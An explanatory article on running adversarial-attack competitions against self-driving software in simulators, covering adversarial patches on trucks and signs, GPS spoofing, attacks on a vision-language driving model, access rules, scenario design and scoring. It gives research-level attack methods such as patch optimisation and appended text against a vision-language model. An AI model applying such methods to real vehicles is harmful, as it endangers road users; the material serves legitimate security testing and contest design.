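# Designing adversarial attack competitions for autonomous driving in simulators

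## What a simulated attack competition is

In a simulated attack competition, entrants try to make self-driving software fail on a virtual road. The organiser provides the software and the road, and defines what counts as failure. Entrants design the attack, which may be an image on the side of a truck, a path for another car to follow or a false satellite position. Security researchers have run these competitions since 2020, mostly at hacker conventions and computer vision conferences. The format lets a hundred teams attack the same car without endangering anyone.

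A task planned for the 2021 edition of DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, shows how an entry works. The forum user Dark Tangent posted the organisers' proposal, *AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*, before the event. The organisers had in mind real incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle such as a white truck. A competitor makes an image and uploads it to the contest's website. The organisers' server puts the image on a virtual white truck that blocks the path of a simulated car. The car runs a simple driving program that relies on an object detector, a neural network that marks and labels the things in a camera image. The entry succeeds if the image hides the truck from the detector, so that the car drives into the truck instead of braking. The competitor gets back a verdict and a video of the drive.

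The target system is the software that competitors try to make fail, either a whole driving program or one part of it. The uploaded image is an adversarial patch, a printed-looking image placed on a surface to make a vision model err. The scene consists of the road, truck, traffic, weather and light. It becomes a scenario when the organiser adds a route, starting conditions and timed events. The organiser also needs a clean run, the same test without any attack. If the car hits a plain white truck in the clean run too, a crash in the attacked run is not evidence that the patch worked.

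### Inside the driving system

A driving agent is a complete program that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. The textbook design has five parts, each of which feeds the next.

Perception comes first, turning camera images, and often distance measurements from a laser scanner (lidar), into a list of objects and lane lines with their positions. Tracking links these detections from one frame (a camera image or a sweep of another sensor) to the next, so a cyclist the detector briefly misses stays on the list. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed. Control converts the path into pedal and steering commands, often with a PID controller, which corrects the car's course in proportion to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

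The order of these stages matters to an attacker because an error in perception has no effect on the driving if a later stage corrects it. The DEF CON contest's organisers used this in 2022, when they added tracking to a task about hiding a stop sign. The forum user number6 explained in *Auto Driving CTF* that hiding the sign in only a few frames would no longer work. Other tasks target a later stage. For example, a competitor who steers a neighbouring car can try to make the target car mispredict its path and swerve into something else.

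Many agents do not keep the five parts separate. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks at the open-source agents that research teams submitted to a public driving contest between 2019 and 2023. In most of the nine agents it lists, a neural network takes in the sensor data and outputs waypoints, a short list of positions the car should pass through, which a PID controller then follows. In a few, the network outputs steering, throttle and brake directly. Some agents also have fixed rules that can override the network, for instance when its waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route.

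### What the simulator does

Most of these contests that involve actual driving use a simulator built on a video game engine, usually CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Such a simulator stores the state of the world, including the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, the colour of the traffic lights and the position of the sun. Time advances in short steps. At each step the simulator applies the latest commands to the car, works out how everything moves, and then renders the image each of the car's cameras would take from its new position and computes the other sensors' readings. The agent receives all this and sends back its next commands.

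The agent therefore interacts with the simulated world only through a narrow interface. In the one that Wong and colleagues used, the agent receives images, lidar data and GPS positions, and returns steering and acceleration values. An organiser can change the simulated world without inspecting or modifying the agent's software. Wong and colleagues did this by loading their own patches onto surfaces in a running CARLA scene. A contest server can do the same with patches that competitors upload.

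The truck task is a closed-loop test, in which the driving system's actions change the input it receives next. Suppose the patch hides the truck for half a second and then stops working. The car has come closer in the meantime, and whether it can still stop depends on its speed, its brakes and the distance left. Running the simulation shows whether it stops in time.

An open-loop test uses recorded or pre-rendered input, and the system's output has no effect on what comes next. If the system commands full braking at frame 40, frame 41 still comes from a car that did not brake. These tests need less computation because no physics simulation has to run alongside the model, and every entry receives exactly the same input. They can show that the system gave a wrong output, but they can at best estimate whether the car would have crashed.

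### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong output. The alteration may be a faint change to every pixel of an image, too small for a person to notice. It may also be a patch, which covers only one surface but can be as conspicuous as the rules allow. A patch has to keep working as the car approaches and the viewing angle changes.

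Competitors can draw a patch by hand and hope. The more systematic way is to treat the patch as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, Wong and colleagues look for the patch *p* that minimises

Σ *A*(*M*(*x* + *p*)),

where the sum runs over many images *x* of the approach to the patch, *M* is the model, *x* + *p* is the image with the patch projected into it at the right size and angle, and *A* is a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. For a model that outputs a braking value *b* between 0 and 1, and an attacker who wants the car to stop for no reason, *A* is simply 1 − *b*. The full version has extra terms, among them one that favours printable colours.

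How well an attack works depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which way to change each pixel of the patch. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs. The attacker can then submit many variants and keep what works, or build the attack on a different model and rely on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works against another. Access can also differ between parts of the agent. Wong and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the image model's parameters but nothing about the controller or the override rules behind it.

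The organiser decides how much access competitors have to the model. The task is white-box if the organiser publishes the model and black-box if the model stays on the server, although each verdict the server returns then reveals a little about the model. Many organisers also use a hidden test (a scene, frame set or model that competitors cannot inspect before scoring) so that an attack cannot win just by being tuned to one published case.

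### Capture the flag, and what the organisers wanted

The CTF in AutoDriving CTF stands for "capture the flag", a long-established type of hacking contest. Teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs and prove each break-in with a "flag", usually a secret string of characters that they could not have got otherwise. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) distinguishes two usual formats. In an attack/defence contest, teams attack each other's systems while protecting their own. In a jeopardy contest, they work through independent tasks for points.

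AutoDriving CTF is a jeopardy contest. Besides attack tasks, it has had forensic tasks, in which players work out from logs what went wrong in an incident, and detection tasks, in which they look for faked sensor data. The 2021 plan included a few tasks with a conventional flag, but for most tasks the organisers have to run the entry through a driving system and judge the result. This is much harder than checking a flag in an ordinary CTF, because the same entry may produce a different result when the simulation is run again.

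The organisers gave three aims. The first was to make security professionals aware of the risks and encourage them to propose defences. The second was to let players learn attack and defence in an environment that is "well-controlled, repeatable, and visible". The third was to build a collection of vulnerable driving components for later research. The wording of the first aim softened from demonstrating the risks of "poorly designed" systems in 2021 and 2022 to demonstrating the security implications of design decisions by 2024, in DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF* announcement.

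These aims conflict somewhat. To raise awareness, a contest needs dramatic videos and easy entry, but to build a research collection, it needs careful measurement. The organisers kept entry easy. Most tasks require no background in driving software or machine learning, and a player can start with a photo editor or a short Python script. Beginners do not necessarily win, however. Qi Alfred Chen, whose team won the first such contest in 2020, attributed the victory mainly to his group's research on the security of self-driving systems.

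### From 2020 to 2026

Baidu Security, part of the Chinese technology company Baidu, hosted that first contest on 26 September 2020. Murray, writing for the University of California, Irvine, calls it the world's first CTF on autonomous driving security. Twenty-four teams competed for 24 hours, and Chen's team from Irvine took the lead in the last hour.

The contest moved to DEF CON the following August, sponsored by Baidu's CTF organisation and the University of California, Irvine, according to Capozziello's *Team Cacti places fifth at Baidu Autodriving Capture the Flag competition* (2021). It again lasted 24 hours. Because of the pandemic, the competition was online and every task ran in a simulator. More than 100 teams took part and 93 got valid scores, according to number6, writing a year later. For 2022, the organisers planned a mix of online and on-site tasks, some with real vehicles.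 DEF CON's undated notice, *AutoDriving CTF contest*, is for another mixed edition, probably in 2023. The 2024 edition appears to be the latest. The announcements for these later editions don't give turnout, so it is hard to tell whether the contest grew.

Academic conferences began hosting these competitions in 2023. CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, held a challenge based on SafeBench, a test platform built on CARLA. SafeBench's organisers opened the challenge on 1 March 2023 and closed submissions on 1 June, with separate tracks for attackers and defenders. In 2024, a CVPR workshop on adversarial machine learning held a challenge on black-box attacks against large vision models of the kind that carmakers might adopt. It ran from 15 March to 20 May (CVPR, 2024). The same workshop series also had a challenge session in 2025, but the published schedule does not show whether it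 concerned driving.

Two more competitions followed, one probably in 2026 and the other certainly. In the first, the *Adversarial Driving Scene Generation Challenge*, entrants redirect one background vehicle in a real traffic scene. Its organisers give no year, but 2026 is likely because they build on a 2025 paper and the challenge's host, the winter computer vision conference WACV, scheduled its 2026 workshops for 6 and 7 March. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 teams entered the other contest, which opened on 19 March, and that 21 of them reached the second phase, which ended on 16 May.

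The first contest was a CTF, which gives a team one day and lets it watch its car crash on video. The later workshop contests give teams weeks, which is enough time for heavy optimisation. In both 2026 challenges, the target system responds to stored or pre-rendered images and does not drive.

### How driving contests differ

Ordinary driving contests are older and more familiar than attack competitions. In the CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge, which began in 2019, teams submit a driving agent and the organiser sets routes full of hazards for it to drive. The organiser ranks agents by a driving score that accounts for how much of the route they complete, their collisions and their traffic violations. CARLA's organisers did not hold the challenge in 2025.

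In an attack contest, the organiser supplies the driver and competitors earn points for making it collide. This is harder to organise in one respect, because competitors have every reason to look for the easiest weakness to exploit, whether in the driver, the simulator or the rules. A driving contest can tolerate an odd scenario, since it affects all agents alike, but an odd weakness in the organiser's driver can distort the scores of an attack contest. The obvious exploit would be to ram the target with another car, which both AutoDriving CTF and the WACV challenge forbid.

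Some contests do not fit this division exactly. Baidu's 2020 contest included a race between cars that the entrants had programmed, and SafeBench's defence tracks asked for robust models. Software testing also has related competitions, in which entrants supply programs that search for failures. In the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), six such tools competed to trigger failures in two driving agents, and the organisers assessed how effectively the tools found failures and how varied those failures were.

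### What the organiser has to decide

The organiser chooses the target system first, because it limits the other choices. For example, an adversarial patch is useless against a planner that receives the true positions of all vehicles directly from the simulator. The organiser then chooses a scene in which an attack has a fair chance of succeeding but the run ends safely without one. Finally, the organiser sets limits on what competitors may change and by how much, since an entrant who could repaint everything in the simulation would always win.

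Organisers then choose the form of the test cases. They can use recorded frames instead of a live drive, but the test is then open-loop, meaning that the car's actions don't affect the frames that follow. They also need a scoring rule to rank the entries. The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack causes the failure defined in the rules, but many organisers also deduct points for conspicuous changes. The same entry should get the same score on a second run, which takes more work to achieve than one might expect. Finally, organisers decide how realistic the contest should be. Better graphics, livelier traffic or a real car in the laboratory bring it closer to road conditions, but each can make the runs more expensive or harder to repeat.

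## Choosing the driving system to be attacked

The target can be anything from a single neural network to a complete driving agent. Each test takes less computing with a smaller target, but a successful attack reveals less about what a car would do. Organisers have mostly chosen an object detector, a vision-language model that answers questions about a scene, a planner that receives perfect information about the traffic, or a complete agent.

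### A single object detector

In the perception attack track of the 2023 SafeBench challenge, entrants designed textures for traffic objects to mislead a given set of detectors. SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks* lists the standard models Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv5 among them. The score measured how well the detectors' bounding boxes still matched the real objects and did not depend on how any car drove.

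A successful attack on a detector makes it miss or mislabel an object in the tested views, but the car may still avoid the object because later stages can make up for missed detections. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied this effect using patches that hide stop signs. They printed full-size signs with patches from earlier research and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres to measure each detector's miss rate at each distance. In simulation, they then randomly dropped a car's stop-sign detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a controller.

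The most effective patch hid the sign from YOLOv2, an older detector, 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. Yet at 25 to 35 miles per hour, none of the patches made the car run the sign in any setting where it stopped for an unpatched one. The patches worked best at long range. Nearer the sign, where the car had to start braking, the detector found it often enough for the tracker to keep it in its list of objects. The 71.2% also overstates the patch's effect, because YOLOv2 missed the unpatched sign about 66% of the time by the same average and never detected it from more than 20 metres away.

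Wang and colleagues then retrained the patches with two changes. The first matched the sizes of the sign in the training images to what a camera sees on a real approach, where the sign looks small in most frames. The second limited training to the distances at which a miss can still affect braking. For YOLOv2 at 25 miles per hour, with ten runs per patch, they got these results:

| Patch | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, distances that affect braking | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
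|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Realistic sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% |
| Relevant distances | 78.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

If a contest ranked entries by overall miss rate, the first two patches would be only three points apart, even though one never made the car run the sign and the other did so in nine runs out of ten.

The exact violation rates call for some caution because the simulation treated each missed frame as independent. A real detector probably misses a sign for several frames in a row, which would make the tracker lose the sign sooner. The rates also depended heavily on the tracker and on how hard the car braked. With gentle braking at 35 miles per hour, an original patch against YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu's Apollo driving software and in 50% with those of Autoware,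 an open-source alternative. With hard braking, the patch never made the car run the sign under either set of tracker settings.

### A vision-language model

The target in the CVPR 2026 challenge was a model that receives six camera images and answers questions about nearby objects, their motion, the collision risk and what the car should do. Competitors could alter the images and append text to the questions. A successful attack shows that the model gives wrong answers, and it can expose weaknesses that a detector may not have. The winning team, for example, wrote meaningless strings of characters across every camera image and blurred the objects that mattered for the answers.

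No controller acted on the answers, so the contest did not test whether a wrong answer would change the driving. Zhang and colleagues suggest closed-loop tests for future editions. In the second phase, one team submitted unaltered images and questions and still scored 36.71, because the judging model marked down many of the clean answers. The winner scored 76.63.

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) attacked SimLingo, a complete driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera image and turns the model's output into driving commands. They hid a stop-sign patch in a picture of a red camellia and put it on a virtual pedestrian's T-shirt near a junction in CARLA. With the pedestrian standing still, the patch raised the average number of stop-sign reports per run from 10.1 to 18.2, but the car never made a full stop for the nonexistent sign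 in ten runs.

The attack worked only when two pedestrians each wore half of the patch and walked along with the car, which stopped in five out of ten runs. But the plain picture of the flower, without the adversarial pattern, stopped the car in three out of ten, and pedestrians in ordinary clothes stopped it once. Ten runs are too few to show that the pattern had any effect beyond that of the flower. An organiser who scored only the stop-sign reports would have missed both problems.

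### A planner with perfect perception

SafeBench also had two planning tracks. In the defence track, the agent got the positions of surrounding vehicles, the state of the traffic lights and the route directly from the simulator. In the attack track, entrants designed scenarios to make agents collide or fail to finish the route.

If a planner with perfect information crashes, the fault can't lie in perception, so failures are easier to attribute than with any other target that drives the car. The result doesn't show how the planner would cope with real perception, in which positions arrive late and contain errors. Those errors might make the crash worse or lead the car into a different situation. The crash may also have been unavoidable, which the organiser can check by having a second planner drive the same scenario.

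### A complete driving agent

Wong and colleagues tested what happens when a patch misleads the neural network but the rest of the agent keeps working. They took three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, the public ranking used for the CARLA challenge. All three drive from camera images without lidar. NEAT's network outputs waypoints, Rails' network outputs steering and pedal commands, and TCP's outputs both. They ran the tests on a straight stretch (Road #5) and a right-hand bend (Turn #2) in Town 2, one of CARLA's ready-made maps. Without the patch, all three agents drove through both with no infractions.

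The first attack goal was to make the car stop for no reason on the straight road. For TCP, the researchers compared a road without a patch, a patch of random noise, a patch optimised without allowing for the simulator's lighting, and one that allowed for it. Only the last one stopped the car, and three repetitions gave the same result. The noise patch is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that the car stops for any strange square on the road. Patches corrected for lighting also stopped NEAT and Rails.

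The second goal was to steer TCP and NEAT out of their lane. On the straight road, the patches were meant to pull the car left into oncoming traffic, and in the bend they were meant to make it go straight on. All of these patches failed at first, although they misled the networks. On the straight road, for instance, TCP's aim angle (the direction the agent computes from its predicted waypoints) swung left, but the agent sent no left-turn command to the car.

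Wong and colleagues then disabled parts of the agents to find out what had blocked the attack. Both agents have GPS-based rules that override waypoints far off the route. The same patches made the car leave its lane when the researchers switched off TCP's rules, but the car still followed the bend when they switched off NEAT's. They attributed this to NEAT's PID controller.

They also bypassed the networks and set the aim angle to a constant left turn. Both cars left their lanes, but only when the rules were off. NEAT's controller therefore lets a strong, steady command through, so the patch's effect was probably too weak or too brief. Finally, they checked the routes in all the leaderboard's driving scenarios and found that the GPS-based rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2.

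The study is small, covering two locations in one town, and it mentions repetitions only for the stopping test on TCP. It reports no steering attack on Rails, which doesn't use GPS targets and so lacks this protection. The attacker also knew nothing about the rules, and one who knew them might aim for a deviation too small to trigger them.

Even so, the experiments strongly suggest that a driving attack shouldn't be judged by the network's output alone. A contest scored on TCP's aim angle would have rewarded the steering patches even though the car would have stayed in its lane. For the stopping patches, scoring the network alone would have given the right result, because none of the three agents overruled the stop. The organiser can't know which case applies without running the whole agent at least once.

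Complete agents are not always this robust. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of two agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, without querying them or knowing their parameters. Constant blur, meant to imitate sound waves disturbing a camera's image stabiliser, cut TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74.24 to 1.47. InterFuser generally held up better under the study's three attacks, which the researchers credit to its safety controller. But that controller also made InterFuser so cautious that, even without an attack, it ran out of time with a quarter of the route left.

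InterFuser scored higher in several attacked runs than in its clean run. TransFuser's results were also erratic. Mild electromagnetic interference in every fourth frame cut its score to 12.96, while stronger interference at the same interval left it at 100. These results all come from a single route, and an organiser using such a test could not tell whether one attack outperformed another because it was better or by chance.

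The agent must also be able to do what the task assumes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tried 27 available agents for their stop-sign experiment, and only SimLingo stopped fully at a stop sign and drove on where there was none. The researchers suspect that the leaderboard's penalty for running a stop sign is so mild that agents learn to ignore the signs. If an organiser used one of the other 26 agents for a task about hiding stop signs, competitors might earn points for behaviour that occurs without an attack.

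Choosing a complete driving system as the target doesn't help much if its output never moves the car. The *Adversarial Driving Scene Generation Challenge* at WACV targets end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path. Because the images are pre-rendered, the contest can show that the planned path was bad, but not whether a controller or a rule would have corrected it.

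### Why isolated models remain useful

Simulating driving takes a lot of computation. In the CARLA challenge, each entry had to complete 10 routes in two weather conditions, five times each, or 100 drives in total. The CARLA leaderboard's terms provide a dedicated cloud machine for each submission and limit teams to 20 submissions a month. If all 54 teams in the CVPR 2026 challenge had used their allowance of two submissions a day on a 100-drive test, the organisers would have had to simulate 10,800 drives a day.

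Failures are also easier to diagnose in an isolated model. If a complete agent stays in its lane, the patch may have had no effect on the network, or a rule may have cancelled the effect. Wong and colleagues could tell which had happened only because they recorded the network's inputs and outputs along with the car's speed, steering and position. An organiser who wants competitors to learn from a failed attack has to record the same data and share at least some of it.

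A result on a detector can also matter for every car that uses that detector, whereas the finding that steering attacks fail in 30% of a town applies to TCP with its particular thresholds. For research on models or their defences, a model in isolation may well be the better target, provided the organiser doesn't describe the winning entry as an attack that crashes cars.

A competition can also combine an isolated model with closed-loop driving. The truck task in AutoDriving CTF wraps a detector in a driving program so simple that competitors can follow every step from detection to braking. A larger contest could score all entries on the isolated model, then test only the best in closed loop. If even that takes too many resources, the results of Wang and colleagues suggest counting missed detections only at the distances where they affect braking.

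### What competitors may know and learn

Access rules influence which attacks win. If the organiser publishes the model's weights, the winning attack will probably be closely fitted to that one model. Publishing the weights also lets competitors test on their own machines, which reduces the load on the server. This suits a contest meant to measure the worst an informed attacker could do.

The organiser should then state which parts and which version are public. In the CVPR 2026 challenge, the runners-up calculated gradients through the known model, while the winners wrote that they had no access to the official targets' parameters or gradients. If the target is a complete agent, the organiser should also state whether its controller and rules are public. Wong and colleagues recommend studying attackers who also know the agent's code or settings. A contest could test such attackers directly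 by publishing the agent's rules in a second round.

If submissions are unlimited, competitors can search for an attack by trial and error entirely on the contest server. The CVPR 2026 contest allowed only two a day, so each team had at most 40 in the second phase. The winners therefore built a substitute for the official evaluation, with their own vision-language model and their own judging model. They ran a genetic algorithm on this substitute, repeatedly recombining and altering the best character strings over 12 generations of 32 strings each. A limit like this protects the hidden parts of the contest and the organiser's budget, but it favours teams that can afford to run such a substitute.

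Testing on a substitute can also mislead competitors. When the runners-up gave some types of question much more weight in their optimisation, their local score rose from 65.72 to 84.23, but their official score fell from 71.25 to 62.37. They thought the attack had become too specialised to the known model, although their local tests used only small samples of the scenes.

That contest gave competitors a single score that combined how wrong the answers were with penalties for changing the images and questions. One team that wrote warning phrases into the images found that 12-pixel text scored 1.33 points more than 16-pixel text. The team could not tell whether the smaller text misled the models more or just altered the images less. Zhang and colleagues propose showing competitors the separate components in future. AutoDriving CTF gives more detail by returning a video, in which a beginner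 can see at what distance the patch stopped working. More detailed feedback helps competitors improve faster, but it also reveals more about a hidden target.

An organiser who wants attacks that transfer between models can add a hidden model late in the contest, as the CVPR organisers did in the second phase. The team that led the first phase finished fifth, and the team that was 18th in that phase finished second. The winners used visible characters, which did not depend on any particular model's gradients. The runners-up used gradients, but they randomly resized the images and smoothed the changes during optimisation to make the result less dependent on the details of one network.

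Transfer may explain only part of the change in the rankings. The runners-up also doubled the maximum change per pixel and optimised for longer, the scenes were new, and two high-placed teams dropped out of the ranking because they did not hand in their reports. Each submission also returned a score that depended partly on the hidden model, so the model was not completely hidden. To measure transfer alone, the organiser would have to run the hidden model once, after submissions close.

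### A permanent leaderboard for attack and defence

Wong and colleagues propose turning experiments like theirs into a permanent leaderboard, where some teams submit attacks and others submit more robust agents, all in the same standard CARLA environments. The existing CARLA leaderboard gives every agent the same interface to the simulator, so an organiser can swap agents without rewriting the attack software. More realistic platforms such as Apollo and Autoware require much more work, because researchers usually have to build their own driving system and scenarios first. The proposal is to start with CARLA and add higher-fidelity systems later.

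Nobody appears to have built such a leaderboard as of October 2026. SafeBench's paired tracks came close in 2023, but they tested detectors and planners separately. Zhang and colleagues also call for defence tracks that give attackers and defenders the same data and the same hidden model.

One obstacle is finding agents to attack. The performance records of earlier agents disappeared when the CARLA Leaderboard moved to a new host in 2025, and the agents that Wong and colleagues attacked date from 2021 and 2022. But the code of many older agents is still available. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used PCLA, a software package that can run 27 leaderboard agents in CARLA and switch between them.

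Attacks are also hard to compare fairly across agents. The agents differ in the number and resolution of their cameras, and Wong and colleagues consider a standard patch size unlikely to work on all of them. They set the patch's resolution separately for each agent and used two larger patches for steering, though one was enough for stopping. A leaderboard would need either a separate ranking for each agent or a common limit on patches, which would make some agents harder to attack merely because of their cameras.

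## Setting up the driving scene

After choosing the driving system, the organiser needs a scenario for it to drive through. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines scenarios without assumptions about the car under test, so the organiser can use one scenario for several driving systems.

Ding and colleagues also describe three levels of scenario detail from earlier research: functional, logical and concrete. "A truck blocks the lane" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a truck 40 to 80 metres ahead and a car travelling at 10 to 15 metres per second. A concrete scenario sets a single value for each parameter, and it is the only kind a simulator can run. Drawing many concrete scenarios from the same ranges tests an attack better than using just one, though a contest with a single scenario is easy to explain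 to competitors.

### Writing the specification

The first step in specifying the scene is to choose a place on the map. Wong and colleagues numbered every straight, bend and junction in CARLA's Town 2, then chose one straight and one bend. The attack must be able to work at the chosen place. For example, a steering task against TCP would be impossible wherever the agent's GPS-based rules block the attack.

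The organiser next sets the route and the car's starting state. The 2024 driving contest at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test ground for automated vehicles, is a good model. Its user manual (Mcity, 2024) gives the start as a pair of coordinates with six decimal places, a heading of 0.326795 radians and a speed of zero. The route is a file of points 10 centimetres apart. A car that starts from rest needs enough road to reach its normal speed before it meets the attack, and two agents may arrive at different speeds. If the task depends on speed, the organiser can start the car already moving.

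Other traffic can follow fixed paths or react to the target car. Ding and colleagues note that fixed paths are less flexible but easier to control. In an attack contest, fixed paths can also make a collision look more serious than it would be if other drivers reacted. For example, if a patch makes the target brake early, a car following a fixed path behind it will drive straight into it.

Weather and light matter whenever the target uses cameras. CARLA's daylight, for example, bleaches the colours of a patch, which can make an attack fail. Competitors therefore need to know the time of day and the weather, or at least their ranges.

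The organiser then names the surface or actor that competitors control. In AutoDriving CTF, this has been a truck, an area of road, the face of a stop sign or a neighbouring car. The specification should give its exact position and size, which determine how large the attack looks from the target car and how long it stays in view.

Some scenarios also need an event to start the test, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If the pedestrian moves at a fixed time, a slightly slower car may arrive after the danger has passed. It is usually better to start the event when the car comes within a set distance.

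Finally, the run needs to end when the car collides with something, leaves its lane or reaches the end of the route. It also needs a time limit, because otherwise it would never end if the car stopped for no reason. The limit must be long enough for a cautious agent to finish the route when it isn't under attack.

### The white truck

Baidu's 2020 contest already included a task with a truck blocking the road, according to UC Irvine (2020). In the 2021 version that Dark Tangent posted, the truck is in the car's path from the beginning, so no event has to start the test. The run ends when the car hits the truck or stops in front of it.

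The proposal leaves the distance, the speed and the weather open, although they largely determine how hard the task is. Suppose the detector normally recognises the truck at 40 metres. The car reacts half a second later, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and doesn't release the brake. From a speed of *v* metres per second, it needs a distance of

*d* = 0.5*v* + *v*²/12

to stop. At 12 metres per second (27 miles per hour), *d* is 18 metres. The patch must therefore hide the truck all the way from 40 metres down to 18, which takes 1.8 seconds, or about 37 frames from a camera that records 20 per second. At 18 metres per second, *d* is 36 metres and the patch needs to work for only four or five frames. At 20 metres per second, the car can't stop in time even for a plain truck.

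Changing the driving speed by a few metres per second can make a difficult task trivial, and then useless as a test. The organiser should therefore measure the actual target's detection distance and braking before setting the speed.

The truck's orientation also matters. In a demonstration for the NDSS security symposium, DiPalma, Wang and colleagues identified the back of a box truck as an effective place for a patch. A truck standing across the road shows its longer side, which gives competitors more room. This view is also less common, so the detector may be worse at recognising the truck even without a patch.

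### The road graffiti

The second task targets lane keeping. The car drives along a straight road and steers using a lane detector, a neural network that finds the lane lines in each camera frame. Competitors supply an image for a marked area of the road surface. To succeed, the image must change the shape of the detected lane lines in a certain number of frames and make the car leave its lane.

The attack has to pull the car consistently in one direction because the steering system corrects towards the middle of the detected lane in each new frame. If the patch shifts the detected lane left in one frame and right in the next, the corrections cancel out. As Dark Tangent explains, the car then zigzags instead of drifting out of the lane. In a contest that counted only frames with distorted lane lines, this failed attack could score as well as a successful one.

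The number of frames sets the difficulty, as a rough calculation shows. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres wide, a centred car has 85 centimetres on each side. Suppose each successfully attacked frame moves it 3 centimetres to the left. The patch must then work in 29 frames to bring the car's side to the line. If it works in 40 frames but pulls left in 25 and right in 15, the car ends up only 30 centimetres from the centre. Real steering is more complicated, because the car's heading carries over from one frame to the next and the car steers back towards the centre in any frame without an attack.

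The attack also changes what the camera records. As the car drifts left, the patch moves to the right in the image and appears at a different angle. A patch that works only from the centre of the lane will stop working as the car begins to leave the centre. The more frames the task requires, the more off-centre views the patch has to work from.

The organisers planned to make the task harder by requiring more frames or by withholding the model. An organiser can also increase the number of frames required by changing the road. In the example above, a 4.5-metre lane would increase it from 29 to 45. But if the patch is in view for only 40 frames, no image could succeed, so the organiser should build at least one working attack before opening the task.

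### The clean run

Before the contest opens, the target must drive every scenario correctly without an attack. In the graffiti task, the car must stay in its lane on a road without graffiti. The AutoDriving CTF organisers prepared a demonstration of normal and attacked driving for both this task and a GPS spoofing task.

When an agent already drives poorly without an attack, an attack can lower its score only slightly, as results from the SafeBench platform show. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared dangerous scenarios with benign versions that differed only in that the other vehicles drove on autopilot. It gave each agent an overall score, a weighted combination of ten measures on which higher is better. The score of an agent trained with a method called SAC, using only a few numbers about its surroundings as input, fell from 0.833 in the benign scenarios to 0.497 in the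 dangerous ones. The score of an agent trained with another method, PPO, using camera images as well, fell only from 0.613 to 0.589.

The PPO agent looks more robust if one compares only the drops in performance, but it drove badly even without an attack. It would be a poor target in an attack contest, because competitors could take credit for many failures their attacks didn't cause. The organiser also needs the clean-run check to show whether the agent passes each scenario that counts towards the score, not just its average over many scenarios.

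The car should also stop with some room to spare when there is no attack. In the truck example, a car at 19 metres per second stops about 40 centimetres short of a plain truck. At 20 frames per second it travels 95 centimetres between frames, so if the detector misses the truck in one frame, the car hits it. Almost any picture on the truck might cause such a miss. An organiser can check for this by running the scenario with a harmless image, as Wong and colleagues did with random noise. If the car still crashes, the task needs a lower speed or a greater distance.

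### Turning one scenario into many

Organisers can vary distance and weather systematically, since a single concrete scenario can't show whether an attack works from 30 metres as well as from 50, or in rain as well as in sunshine. Xu and colleagues began with eight types of pre-crash situation from a list by the US road safety agency NHTSA and designed ten routes for each. The routes differ in their number of lanes, signs and surroundings, and include junctions and bridges.

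Four algorithms then searched for dangerous variants of each route. Learning-to-collide adjusts the starting positions of other road users, and AdvSim changes the paths of surrounding vehicles. Carla Scenario Generator tries combinations of parameters on a grid under a set of rules. Adversarial Trajectory Optimization also searches for dangerous paths, but within explicit constraints. Each algorithm produced nine or ten variants per route, for a total of 3,140 scenarios. The researchers ran them all with four driving agents and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed.

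| Type | What the car faces | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight obstacle | A cyclist or pedestrian appears, usually from behind an obstacle | 400 | 228 |
| Turning obstacle | A cyclist or pedestrian appears while the car turns | 400 | 164 |
| Lane changing | A slow vehicle ahead, with another vehicle in the next lane | 390 | 389 |
| Vehicle passing | A blocked lane, with oncoming traffic in the other | 390 | 389 |
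| Red-light running | A crossing vehicle ignores a red light | 390 | 288 |
| Unprotected left turn | A vehicle comes straight on from the opposite direction | 390 | 319 |
| Right turn | A vehicle crosses in front of the turning car | 390 | 284 |
| Crossing negotiation | Another vehicle crosses a junction without traffic lights | 390 | 291 |

The selection made the set more dangerous but also changed its mix of scenarios. Turning obstacles fell from 13% of the scenarios to 7%, while almost all the lane-changing and vehicle-passing scenarios were kept. An overall score on the selected set therefore depends relatively little on turning performance. An organiser can avoid this by keeping a fixed number of scenarios of each type.

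The choice of agents used to select scenarios also affects the results. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least two of the four agents crashed, so the four would average a collision rate of at least 50% on the final set if they drove the same way again. Their actual average was about 75%. Another agent, trained with PPO and given a map-like view from above, crashed in 41.6% of scenarios, compared with 60.3% for the PPO agent among the four. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower collision rates to the view from above, but part of the difference may come from the selection, because the scenarios were not chosen for making the agent with that view crash.

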